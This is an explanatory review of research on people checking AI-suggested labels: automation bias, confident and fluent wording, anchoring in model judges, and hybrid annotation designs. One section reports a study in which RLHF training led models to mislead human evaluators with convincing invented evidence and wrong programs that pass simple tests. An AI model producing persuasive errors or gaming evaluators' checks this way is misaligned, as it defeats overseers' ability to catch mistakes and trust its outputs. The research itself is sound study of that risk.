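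For some items, experts can't supply a clear standard. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) asked specialists with doctorates to label texts from two earlier studies. The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where language models agreed, but only 60% of the time where the models disagreed. If a suggestion leads everyone to choose the same label for one of the harder texts, that label shouldn't be called an error, but the project would be recording a settled answer to a question that divides specialists.

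### Experts working with newer models

The experiments with GPT-4 used versions from late 2023 and early 2024, and current models are much stronger. Better suggestions should do less harm when people accept them, as Fort and Sagot's two programs illustrate. Better suggestions may also be harder to judge. An expert who accepts 95% of a strong model's labels could be agreeing with good answers or paying little attention.

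*Pre-annotation Matters* (Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff) compared three programs that proposed syntactic labels for an Alsatian dialect. Annotators adjusted how much they corrected according to how good the proposals seemed, and the final labels were of good quality. This suggests that people are likely to correct visibly poor proposals, but they may correct too little when proposals look better than they are. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a review of labelling in education research, cites evidence that a language model's suggestions can lower people's accuracy when the model is wrong.

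Language models now assist experts in high-stakes work. *ROBoto2* (2025) describes a system that helps experts judge whether a clinical trial's design could have biased its results. The experts see the model's answers and supporting evidence, and can change any of them. The researchers can count these changes, but they acknowledge that the count doesn't show how far the answers influenced the experts. Measuring that influence, which they leave to future work, would require some experts to assess the same trials without the model's answers.

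## Why do people accept wrong suggestions, and does fluent wording make it worse?

An annotator may accept a wrong label to save effort or because they trust the machine, and the label looks the same in the data either way. The reason matters when choosing a remedy, since better pay might help when annotators are saving effort but do nothing when they trust the machine too much.

Beck and colleagues take four possible causes from research on survey coding, in which one person checks the code another has assigned to a survey answer. Each would produce a different experimental result.

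| Possible cause | What an experiment could change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Saving effort | How much work it takes to reject a suggestion | More work leads to fewer rejections |
| Relying on first impressions | Whether the first few suggestions are right | People miss more errors after a good start |
| Trusting the source | Who people think made the suggestion | People miss more errors from a source they trust |
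| Expecting consistency | Whether a wrong suggestion fits the pattern of earlier ones | People miss more errors that fit the pattern |

An annotator may also simply not know enough to recognise the error, in which case more effort or less trust might not help.

### Checking emissions figures

Beck and colleagues had 2,784 online workers each check ten emissions figures attributed to an AI. The same three tables always came first. The researchers scored only the other seven, for which four of the suggested figures were wrong and three were right. They randomly varied three things:

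- whether people who rejected a figure had to type the right one
- whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong
- whether the most accurate 10% of workers would earn a bonus of £0.75

They didn't test whether people expect the system to be consistent, because the experiment couldn't show what pattern anyone expected.

How often people caught an error depended heavily on its type. They caught 82% of errors such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures that belonged to a different year or category of emissions. They caught only 31% of figures that broke the rules about what to count, even though the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen.

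People also struggled with a correct suggestion about BlackBerry's emissions, which only 21% accepted. Recognising it as correct required some knowledge of the two ways companies report emissions from purchased electricity. Trusting the AI or wanting to save effort would not make people reject a correct answer, so at least some of the mistakes came from not understanding the task.

### Why accuracy didn't fall when corrections took more work

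People rejected fewer suggestions when they had to type a correction, and they missed more of the wrong ones, as we would expect if they were saving effort. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and a statistical model that also accounted for the workers' characteristics found no difference in accuracy. The paper's abstract describes the result as reduced engagement, which can give the impression that the work got worse.

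Accuracy held up because people also rejected fewer right suggestions. With three right and four wrong suggestions, an overcorrection rate of *o* and an undercorrection rate of *u*, accuracy is

$$A = \frac{3(1-o) + 4(1-u)}{7}$$

If the requirement raised *u* by 3 percentage points, accuracy would stay the same if *o* fell by 4 points and would rise by 2 points if *o* fell by about 9. If the BlackBerry table was one of the seven, it probably contributed. Anyone who doubted that figure but didn't bother to type a replacement got it right.

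Some of the change may reflect better checking. Someone who has to enter the right figure must look for it in the table, and may discover that the AI's figure was right. Others may look, fail to find a better figure, and give up and accept a wrong one. The experiment doesn't show how often either happened, so the evidence that the requirement made people more willing to accept suggestions is stronger than the evidence that it made them careless.

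Most projects have a larger share of correct suggestions than this experiment did, so a push towards accepting them would improve overall accuracy more, but the remaining errors would still come from the machine. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, so that rejecting a suggestion doesn't create extra work for the judges.

Another way to remove the incentive is to make accepting a suggestion take work too. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) describes an experiment in which 65 students had to write a short reason for every AI writing suggestion they accepted or rejected, while another 65 made the same decisions without giving reasons. A reason for accepting may still be easier to write than a reason for rejecting.

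### First impressions and trust

In the emissions experiment, people handled the later suggestions about equally well whether the first three were all right or all wrong. This counts against a strong effect of first impressions, but the test had two weaknesses. Some people presumably didn't notice the early errors, so those errors couldn't have lowered their opinion of the AI. The instructions also included a positive and a negative example, so everyone had probably already seen that the AI could be wrong.

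People's existing attitudes predicted their performance better. In a separate survey at least a week before the emissions task, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views missed more errors and were less accurate. Workers who hadn't taken the survey performed much like those with favourable views.

This fits the idea that people accept suggestions from sources they trust, but the researchers could only measure attitudes, not assign them, so sceptics may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they read. Schroeder and colleagues assigned their "from AI" heading at random and found it made little difference, but knowing the source may not change how much people trust AI.

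Sceptics also rejected more correct suggestions, so their advantage depends on how often the machine is wrong. Suppose a sceptic accepts 30% of wrong suggestions and rejects 25% of correct ones, while an enthusiast accepts 40% of wrong ones and rejects 20% of correct ones. If four in seven suggestions are wrong, as in the experiment, the sceptic is more accurate, by 72% to 69%. If only one in 20 is wrong, the enthusiast is more accurate, by 79% to 75%. A project that recruited only sceptics could end up with worse labels overall, even while catching more of the machine's errors.

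### When more effort does help

The bonus had no clear effect in the emissions experiment. This seems to be weak evidence against the idea that people accept wrong suggestions to save effort, because only the top 10% could win the bonus, and trying harder wouldn't help someone who didn't understand the emissions rules.

Mazes are a cleaner test because anyone can solve them with enough effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos et al. (2022) asked people which of four exits a maze led to and showed them an AI's suggestion, which was right 80% of the time. To keep trust from affecting the results, they avoided giving the AI human qualities, revealing its accuracy or, in the main part of the test, telling people whether their answers were right.

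People accepted more wrong suggestions when the mazes were larger and so harder to check, possibly because they made less effort or because their efforts failed more often. But they accepted fewer wrong suggestions in large mazes when each right answer earned a bonus of 50 cents instead of one cent. The mazes were equally difficult under both bonuses, so this is good evidence that people can catch more errors when they have a stronger reason to try.

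The bonus test had only 114 participants, and 50 cents a maze is high pay for crowdwork. Still, the test and the emissions study together suggest that paying for accuracy works best when people can find the right answer and expect to be paid for it.

Vasconcelos et al. also varied how the AI explained its suggestion. Some people saw its route highlighted on the maze, and others had to follow written directions such as "left, up, right". When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with the highlighted route than with written directions, in both medium and large mazes. In a small follow-up, the highlighting changed colour where the route crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion. An explanation can therefore make errors easier to catch if it shows where the machine went wrong.

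### Does easier reading make a claim seem truer?

Language models usually write well even when they are wrong. To test whether good writing makes people more likely to accept a wrong suggestion, an experiment would have to change the wording and keep the claim the same. Suppose a checker comments on the Moon reply, "The date is correct, because Apollo 11 landed in July 1968." A clumsy version of the same false claim might read, "Date it is correct, Apollo 11 the landing was July of 1968."

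Adding "I am certain" to the comment would also make the checker seem more confident, and adding "according to NASA's records" would give the reader a new reason to believe it. Either addition might make people accept the comment more often, but that wouldn't show that fluent writing was responsible.

Processing fluency is how easy information feels to take in. *Illusory implications* explains its link to the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as truer if they have come across it before. Earlier exposure makes the statement easier to process, and people seem to take that ease as a sign of truth. A rival explanation is that people believe any idea they consider and reject it only after further thought.

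Other experiments make a statement easier to process without repeating it. *Processing of veracity cues* describes one by Reber and Schwarz, who showed people true and false statements in black or yellow type on a white background. People judged the easy-to-read black statements true more often than chance, whether or not they were true. They judged the yellow ones true at about the chance rate. The wording was the same in both colors, so the difference must have come from how the statements looked.

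The review *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* reports an experiment by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh in which people judged rhymed sayings to be more accurate than unrhymed ones. Rhyme is somewhat similar to good writing, but judging whether a saying is accurate is quite different from checking a date, which an annotator can look up.

*Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* argues that people rely on ease of reading as a guide because it is right often enough to be useful. If careless writers also tend to get facts wrong, awkward prose is a reasonable warning sign. That sign is less useful with language models because, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, they can state invented facts in the same fluent and confident language as true ones.

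These experiments make it plausible that polished wording makes annotators more likely to accept a wrong suggestion, especially when they don't look anything up. The experiments don't show how large the effect would be in labelling.

### Confident wording

The evidence about confidence is more direct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a model's answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. In one experiment, 179 people saw responses that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Some responses contained only this statement and the answer, while others added a short or long explanation.

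People thought an answer was more likely to be right when its wording was more confident. The shortest version is the best test because only the stated confidence changed. It doesn't test fluency, though, since "I am sure" and "I am not sure" are equally well written. It is also sensible to treat "I am not sure" as a warning, provided the model outputs it more often when it is wrong.

Longer explanations also raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured the probability that a person rates a random right answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of confidence. But longer explanations also contain more reasons, so varying the length doesn't isolate the effect of wording either.

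Statements of confidence can help when they are honest. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a model that sounded sure only when its internal probabilities were high, and found that people would be better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Even then, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, probably because few of them knew enough to find a better answer.

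*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends this work to other languages. Bilingual people answered 60 hard geography questions with help from a model, which expressed varying levels of certainty in English and in their other language. The paper estimates the risk from confident errors by multiplying how often people rely on confident answers by how often such answers are wrong. For example, if people relied on 60% of confident answers and 15% of confident answers were wrong, the risk would be 9%. The estimated risk was highest for Japanese, at nearly 1.6 times the English figure.

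Checking a whole response for errors is closer to what annotators do. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to write either cautiously or assertively, and asked crowdworkers to mark responses that contained factual errors. The researchers then carefully checked a sample themselves. The table shows the percentage of responses that each group marked as containing errors.

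| Style of response | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. This is worrying, but more than the wording changed, because the models wrote a new response for each style. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. The errors in the assertive responses may also have been harder to spot.

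The researchers' own figures are uncertain because they checked only 300 responses for factual errors across five styles. That is about 60 per style, so 24.6% is about 15 responses. In the two other styles, simple and complex language, crowdworkers reported factual errors at about the same rate, which gives little support to the idea that simple wording hides errors.

Hosking and colleagues also found that a poor overall impression can affect judgments about facts. They sometimes paired a response with a prompt it hadn't been written for. Crowdworkers marked more factual errors in these responses, even though the instructions explained that factual accuracy doesn't depend on the prompt. People who see that a response is bad in one way may assume that it is bad in others. A fluent response could benefit from the opposite assumption, although this test varied relevance, not fluency.

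### Explanations that support right and wrong advice

An explanation gives people both something to check and a reason to agree. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested which effect was stronger. Crowdworkers classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school entrance test. All the assisted groups saw an AI's recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short argument for an answer to a logic question. Each group had about 100 people.

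For the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's choice made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out. On beer reviews, people were 88% accurate with explanations and 89% accurate with only the AI's recommendation and confidence. Overall accuracy alone would not have shown that explanations made people worse at catching the AI's errors.

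Book reviews were an exception, with explanations improving accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. The paper suggests that people could easily see the AI's mistakes on these reviews. Workers also learned after every item whether they had been right. One said they stopped following the AI's advice after it led them to two wrong answers. A worker on the beer reviews instead followed the AI every time after getting several items wrong alone. Experience can therefore change how much people rely on a machine, even though the first three suggestions had no clear effect in the emissions experiment.

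These explanations changed much more than the wording. Highlighting can lead someone to read the cheerful opening of a review and skip its negative ending, and an argument for a wrong answer adds new claims. The results also don't contradict the maze study, because a wrong explanation there showed a route passing through a wall, while an argument for a wrong answer may have no such visible flaw.

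People can't rely on their own confidence to tell them whether they have accepted a bad explanation. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked claims using retrieved text, a model's explanations, or both. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average confidence was above 0.6 even when they had reached the wrong answer.

### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

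Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. If people tend to approve convincing errors, this training can reward the model for making them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this by asking people to judge model outputs from before and after training. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, after reading a model's argument for one of them. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases.

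Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but on questions the models got wrong both before and after training, people accepted far more of the wrong answers afterward.

| Task and source of the training signal | Errors accepted before training | Errors accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
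| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Less effort can't easily explain this. People used the full three minutes on the passage questions in both cases. They spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds, compared with 540) and ran slightly more tests. The time limits still matter, because nobody can check every detail of a passage of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words) in three minutes.

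The training changed the content of the models' answers as well as the wording. Their arguments had fewer contradictions and used invented evidence that was more convincing. Their wrong programs also passed the simple tests that people wrote more often. The experiment therefore shows that training can make errors harder to catch, but it doesn't show that smoother wording is the reason.

The programs became harder to read after training, with fewer self-contained parts and a more tangled structure. If ease of reading were the main reason people accept wrong programs, they should have accepted fewer of them, but they accepted more. Wen and colleagues suggest that people who couldn't follow the code relied on their tests, which the programs passed.

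The evidence that confident wording increases trust is strong, because Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording while keeping the answer the same. There is weaker evidence that fluent wording alone has this effect. Colour contrast and rhyme can make statements seem truer, but the experiments with model outputs changed confidence or content along with fluency. A project could test fluency separately by writing a polished and a clumsy version of each wrong suggestion, randomly assigning which one each annotator sees, and comparing how often annotators accept each version.

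### Language models also anchor on earlier judgments

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier judgments affect language models too. Using a model as the checker therefore may not avoid these problems, even though a model doesn't get tired or try to finish early.

Eight models repeatedly scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring rules. In another, it also said that the text was a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers had chosen that earlier score at random from below 4, the mark for an acceptable text, so it had no relation to the text's quality.

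Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when they were given this information. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. With 4 as the pass mark, Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14. These are no longer the latest models, and their results varied widely, so a project should test the model it plans to use.

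The attempt number appeared only alongside the earlier score, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the score itself. A judge might treat any mention of a failed attempt as a bad sign. When GPT-4.1 judged one piece of creative writing, an earlier score of 1 lowered the new score about as much as one of 3.9. On a summary, though, higher earlier scores led to higher new ones. The researchers didn't test earlier scores of 4 or more, so we don't know whether a generous score would make a judge too lenient.

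A second experiment is closer to verification. GPT-4.1 sorted commercial messages into three categories according to whether they followed a company's rules, and the researchers compared its answers with human labels. On 222 messages that an older program had labelled wrongly, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by almost half, from 21.6% when it didn't see the old label to 11.3% when the prompt included that label and the information that came with it.

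The older program had labelled another 219 messages correctly. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 a wrong label for these, its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. When they told it to ignore earlier judgments, its accuracy was 74.4% with or without the wrong label. But the same kind of warning didn't reduce the effect when GPT-4.1 scored a summary, and asking it to reason step by step made the effect larger.

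Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving irrelevant earlier judgments out of the prompt where possible. A model that checks someone else's label must eventually be given that label, but a project can first have the model label the item without it. The same model can do this repeatedly in separate sessions, whereas a person can't simply forget a suggestion they have seen.

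## Does combining tagging and verification lower cost and raise accuracy?

People can't forget a suggestion, so a project that wants both the wider search of tagging and the speed of verification has to decide whether a person or the model labels each item first. Projects combine the two methods in four main ways. The table compares each with having one person tag every item.

| Procedure | Cost | Labels it can miss | Exposure to the machine's influence |
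|---|---|---|---|
| The machine proposes many labels, then a person edits them and adds more | Usually somewhat lower | Those that neither the machine nor the person notices | High, since nobody labels without seeing proposals |
| A person answers first, then sees the machine's answer | Usually higher | Fewest, since person and machine each search separately | None for the first answer, some for the final one |
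| Some people tag, then others verify | Higher, unless cheaper workers do the verifying | Those the taggers miss, unless verifiers can add labels | None, though verifiers see other people's proposals |
| A model decides which items people see | Lowest | Any on the items that nobody sees | Low if people label the selected items blind |

### The machine proposes generously and a person edits

A project can set its checker to flag anything doubtful. People then delete the false alarms and add any faults the checker missed. Deleting false alarms should be quicker than searching for the faults missed by a checker that flags less.

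In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) tested this on 207 short English passages, each with 13 German translations, 12 by machines and one by a person. Professional translators marked the errors in a translation as minor or major, then scored it from 0 to 100. In the assisted version, GPT-4 had already marked likely errors. The translators could delete, change or add marks, and they alone gave the score.

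| | Without GPT-4's marks | With GPT-4's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Time per passage | 58 s | 52 s |
| Time per marked error | 71 s | 31 s |
| Marked errors per passage | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Correlation between two annotators' scores | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Planted errors that annotators marked | 56% | 71% |

The time per marked error fell by more than half, mainly because the time was divided among over three times as many marks. The time per passage fell by only 10%, which is closer to what a project would save. At 58 seconds and 0.45 errors per passage, the time per error would be about 129 seconds, which doesn't quite match the reported figure, so the researchers must have averaged differently. The unaided annotations also appear to come from an earlier study, so the two groups of translators may have differed in speed.

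The value of the extra marks depends on how many flag real errors. GPT-4 proposed an average of 1.51 marks per passage. Judging by the paper's breakdown of edits, translators removed roughly 0.3 of these and added roughly 0.4, though some of those edits only moved a mark by a few characters. Either translators working alone missed most of the errors, or those who were shown GPT-4's marks accepted many on text that was fine.

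Some evidence favours the assisted version. Zouhar and colleagues compared both sets of scores with older expert error annotations, made without GPT-4's marks. The correlation was 0.29 for the assisted scores and 0.24 for the unaided ones. Both figures are low, but the assistance doesn't seem to have made the scores worse.

### Was automation bias low?

Zouhar and colleagues conclude that translators shown GPT-4's error marks still checked the translations themselves. Their best evidence comes from planted errors. They inserted nonsense into some translations, in one case changing the end of a sentence to "the meeting squirrels are never", and made sure GPT-4's marks didn't cover it. Translators who relied on GPT-4 to find errors should have missed these, but the translators shown its marks caught more of them than the unaided translators did.

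This is reassuring about omission errors, at least blatant ones, but subtle mistranslations would be a harder test. Unaided translators also did better on another check of the same items. They scored the damaged version lower than the original 86% of the time, compared with 76% for assisted translators.

The experiment didn't test for commission errors. That would require planting false marks on correct words and counting how many the translators left in place. The translators made about as many edits late in the work as early on, so they apparently didn't become more trusting with time, but they could have been too trusting from the start.

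The reviewers reacted to GPT-4's visible failures, accepting 84% of its marks in the document just before a planted error and 73% in the document just after. This shows they were paying attention. It also suggests that they judged similar marks differently depending on what they had just seen, unless GPT-4's marks happened to be worse in the later documents.

The researchers also argue that the final scores can't result from automation bias, because people assigned them. I don't think that follows, because the translators scored each passage just after seeing GPT-4's marks, and their average score was five points lower than that of unaided translators.

 

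As in the earlier experiments, shared suggestions can also explain part of the higher agreement.

GPT-4's influence matters most when GPT-4 is also one of the systems being evaluated. Both the assisted procedure and GPT-4's marks alone ranked a GPT-4 translation system first. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards systems built on the model that makes the marks, and suggest using two different models to make them.

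The biggest saving would have come from skipping the passages in which GPT-4 found no errors. These made up 23.8% of all passages, and translators also found none in 88% of them. If the project had skipped them all and given each a score of 100, the cost would have been almost a quarter lower, and all but one of the comparisons between pairs of systems would have had the same result.

In the other 12%, or about 3% of all passages, a translator noticed something that GPT-4 missed. Losing those passages hardly affects a ranking based on averages, but they are the most useful ones for learning what the checker misses.

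Editing a machine's proposals may save little time when the labels are complicated. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) compared FrameNet annotation done by people, by a language model, and by people editing the model's work. FrameNet annotation records the type of situation a sentence describes and who plays which role in it. Editing was only slightly faster than working from scratch. People reworked about 65% of the annotation sets and created another 17.5% themselves. They also labelled a smaller share of the essential roles when they started from the model's work, possibly because it influenced their idea of what was good enough.

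### The person answers first

An annotator who tags the Moon reply before seeing the checker's proposals produces a blind label. If the checker then proposes a "wrong date" tag that the annotator missed, the annotator can add it. Saving both the blind and final labels lets the project score the checker against the blind labels and see every change the checker prompted.

The drawback is that the annotator does all the tagging and some checking as well. In an invented example, labelling takes 30 seconds and is right 90% of the time, checking takes 10 seconds, and the machine is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated and never match, the person and the machine disagree on 28% of items. Reviewing only those brings the average time to 32.8 seconds per item, more than twice the 15.4 seconds needed to check and correct the machine's proposals.

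Accuracy doesn't necessarily rise either. Only the person is right on 18% of items and only the model on 8%, for a total of 26%. Annotators would get 18/26, or 69%, of these cases right by always keeping their own answer, so reviewing the disagreements raises accuracy only if they pick the right label more often than that.

Asking people to label an item before they verify the machine's proposal may add little time if most of their time goes to reading the item. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of radiology, people who had to record a provisional decision before seeing an AI's answer took no longer than those who saw it from the start. They were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Committing to an answer first may therefore make people more stubborn as well as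 more independent.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) measured both effects with 199 online workers. People looked at a photograph of a meal and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient on a quarter of the questions. Some people saw its suggestion at once. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first, in which they answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it.

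The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient. The middle column is an estimate calculated from the other two.

| | AI wrong | AI right (estimate) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 40% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 72% | 56% |
| Designs that make people think first | 27% | 67% | 57% |

The thinking designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but overall accuracy barely changed. By this estimate, they also lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right, which was three times as often as it was wrong. If people responded the same way to a more accurate AI, showing its suggestion immediately would produce more right answers than the thinking designs once the AI was right more than about 80% of the time.

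Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs and report their results together, so these figures don't isolate the effect of answering first. They do suggest that thinking first protects people only partly, since 27% is well below the 49% people managed without the AI. A project that overwrites the first answer with the final one could lose many correct labels.

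People found the thinking designs more complex to use. The designs helped people choose both the right ingredient and the best replacement, but mainly those who enjoy demanding mental work. For choosing the ingredient alone, people who enjoy such work and people who don't improved by a similar amount.

*WhoSaidIt*, the study of speaker attributes such as "vegetarian" and "parent", used this order on a large collection without reviewing every text. It started with about 195,000 short texts that people had already labelled. The researchers ran a language model on part of the collection and chose a smaller set for relabelling, in which the model disagreed with the original labels about twice as often as it agreed. One trained annotator per language relabelled these texts without seeing the model's answers, and a senior expert then reviewed some of the remaining disagreements.

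Many labels changed because the guidelines had changed. For example, "This is a vegetarian restaurant" no longer counted as evidence that the speaker was vegetarian. For the labels "male" and "female", kappa between the old and new versions was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian but below 0.1 in English and Chinese, which the researchers attributed to differences in how annotators inferred gender. The low recall of the original labels therefore reflects these differences in rules and interpretation as well as oversight. Disagreement between a blind label and a model can also indicate unclear instructions.

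### Some people tag and others verify

The proposals can also come from people. Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) built *Soylent*, a Microsoft Word add-in that sends text to crowdworkers for proofreading or shortening. They found that roughly 30% of the work on open-ended tasks like these was poor. One worker corrected only one spelling mistake in a paragraph full of errors, and another replaced a single word with ten synonyms.

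Their solution, called Find-Fix-Verify, divides the work into three steps:

1. **Find.** Up to ten workers each mark at least one passage that needs attention. A passage goes forward if at least 20% of them mark it.
2. **Fix.** Three to five workers each rewrite that passage and nothing else.
3. **Verify.** Three to five new workers see the rewrites in random order and vote on them.

Separating the first two steps stops lazy workers from fixing only the easiest error. The 20% threshold keeps a passage even if only two people in ten noticed it. This keeps the search fairly wide, and the later steps can deal with false alarms.

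The crowd found 33 of the 49 errors in five texts, compared with 15 for Word's checker. Together they found 82%, because they tended to find different errors. The crowd's final vote selected a correct replacement for 29 of the 33 errors it had found, even though 28 of the 62 suggested replacements were ungrammatical. Bernstein and colleagues take this as evidence that crowdworkers are much better at checking than at writing.

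The results for shortening are less encouraging. Of 126 rewrites, 37 were ungrammatical. The voters missed 18 of these (49%) and rejected 15 of the 89 grammatical ones (17%). Verification reduced the share of ungrammatical rewrites from 29% to about 20%, and accounted for $0.38 of the $1.41 it cost to shorten an average paragraph.

The difference probably comes from what voters were asked to do. Proofreading voters chose the best replacement, so they only had to recognise one good option, whereas shortening voters had to flag every bad one. As with ImageNet's candidates, people may do better when they compare options than when they decide whether each is acceptable.

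Find-Fix-Verify cannot recover an error that the finders miss, because the voters see only the passages already chosen. Letting the second person add labels would help. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), translation raters revised existing error marks and could add new ones. They changed their own earlier marks least, other people's more, and a machine's most. That order could reflect the quality of the marks or the raters' preference for their own judgments. The researchers also found evidence that a main benefit of the second pass was catching errors missed in the first.

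Dividing the work also lets a project use experts only where it needs them. Voyer, Nygaard and colleagues (2010), in *A Hybrid Model for Annotating Named Entity Training Corpora*, wanted to train a program to find names in Wikipedia articles. In their old procedure, hand-written rules picked out possible names and crowdworkers chose a type for each, such as person or place. The workers never saw names that the rules missed.

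In the new procedure, a trained annotator marks every name without giving its type, and another trained annotator checks the marks. At least five crowdworkers then answer a yes/no question about each name, such as whether it refers to a person. Deciding where a name begins and ends takes training, but most people can tell whether a name refers to a person. Crowdworkers can later add a new type, such as film titles, by answering another yes/no question about the names already marked.

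A program trained to find people's names scored an F1 of 80.7% with the new data and 78.9% with the old. The two versions used different documents, so some of this small difference could be due to the texts. But someone had already corrected the old data by hand, which probably made the gap smaller. Voyer and colleagues don't report what either procedure cost.

### A model decides which items people see

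In the cheapest hybrids, people don't review most items. Hellwig and colleagues cite work by Ni and colleagues, who had GPT-4 label factual claims and accepted its answers when they passed a consistency check. This automated nearly half of the labels and cut the experts' work by about 50%.

In *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) have a language model label every item and explain its choices. A second model uses 150 features of the text, the label and the explanation to estimate which labels are wrong, and people relabel the most doubtful items. According to a summary by Megagon, the lab behind the study, the second model identified wrong labels better than the language model's own probabilities did.

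The researchers also tested whether the people relabelling should see the model's label. Seeing a wrong label made people less accurate, and adding the model's explanation didn't help. When the label was right, more assistance made them more accurate. People judging how two sentences relate were most accurate overall when they saw both the label and the explanation, but assistance made no significant difference when people were identifying a writer's stance.

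These results are a reason for caution about showing people the model's labels, because the items selected for review are the ones most likely to have a wrong label. Suppose 10% of all the model's labels are wrong, but half of those selected for review are. Reviewers who see the labels would then get wrong suggestions five times as often as they would with a random sample. Blind relabelling avoids this, and it costs less than usual because it covers only the selected items.

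### Disagreement as a guide to difficult items

Another option is to let crowdworkers answer everything and send the items they disagree on to experts. *CROWD-IN-THE-LOOP* (Wang, Akbik and colleagues, 2017) compared this with a trained router, a program that predicts in advance which items the crowd will find difficult.

The task was to record who did what to whom in a sentence. A program proposed answers, and workers handled two kinds of question. For some, they checked a proposal, such as "What is being bought in this sentence? Is it: 'stock'?" For others, they had no proposal to check and were asked about a role the program had left empty, such as the seller. The researchers could ask about missing labels because a reference list gives the roles that go with each verb. A project checking chatbot replies could do the same with a list of common faults, although the list would still omit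 faults nobody expected.

Five workers answered each of 2,549 questions.

| Workers who agreed | Questions | Majority answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 1,801 | 122 (7%) |
| Four | 436 | 60 (14%) |
| Three | 278 | 91 (33%) |
| No majority | 34 | 34 (counted as wrong) |

Agreement is a useful guide, but workers were unanimous on 122 of the 307 wrong answers (40%), and experts who see only the disagreements won't correct these mistakes. For example, one sentence reported that the investment company Vanguard was adding phone representatives to help investors. All five workers accepted "Vanguard" as the one helping, but the reference answer was the representatives.

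The router did better because it used question type and sentence complexity, which can show that an item is difficult even when everyone agrees.

| Procedure | Questions for the crowd | Questions for experts | F1 of the final labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 0% | 0% | 0.85 |
| Crowd majority | 100% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Experts settle disagreements | 100% | 27.3% | 0.91 |
| Random split | 66.4% | 33.6% | 0.90 |
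| Router | 66.4% | 33.6% | 0.94 |

The random split used the same number of experts as the router, so the router's four-point advantage comes from its choice of questions. The experiment used the reference labels in place of real experts. Experts who sometimes made mistakes would have lowered the score of every procedure that relied on them.

Compared with sending disagreements to experts, the router is cheaper only if an expert answer costs less than about 53 cents. Five crowd answers cost ten cents, so sending a third of the questions straight to experts saves an average of about 3.4 cents per question, but experts then handle another 6.3% of the questions. Training the router also took around 2,000 questions with known answers.

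### Errors that the model and the person share

Models can also help find mistakes in existing human labels. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, took 640 examples from four datasets that record whether a text is factually consistent with a source. Four language models labelled every example, each using four prompts, and the researchers averaged their answers. Two experts then judged the examples on which the models disagreed with the original label. The experts worked separately before discussing their differences, and saw neither the original label nor the models' answer.

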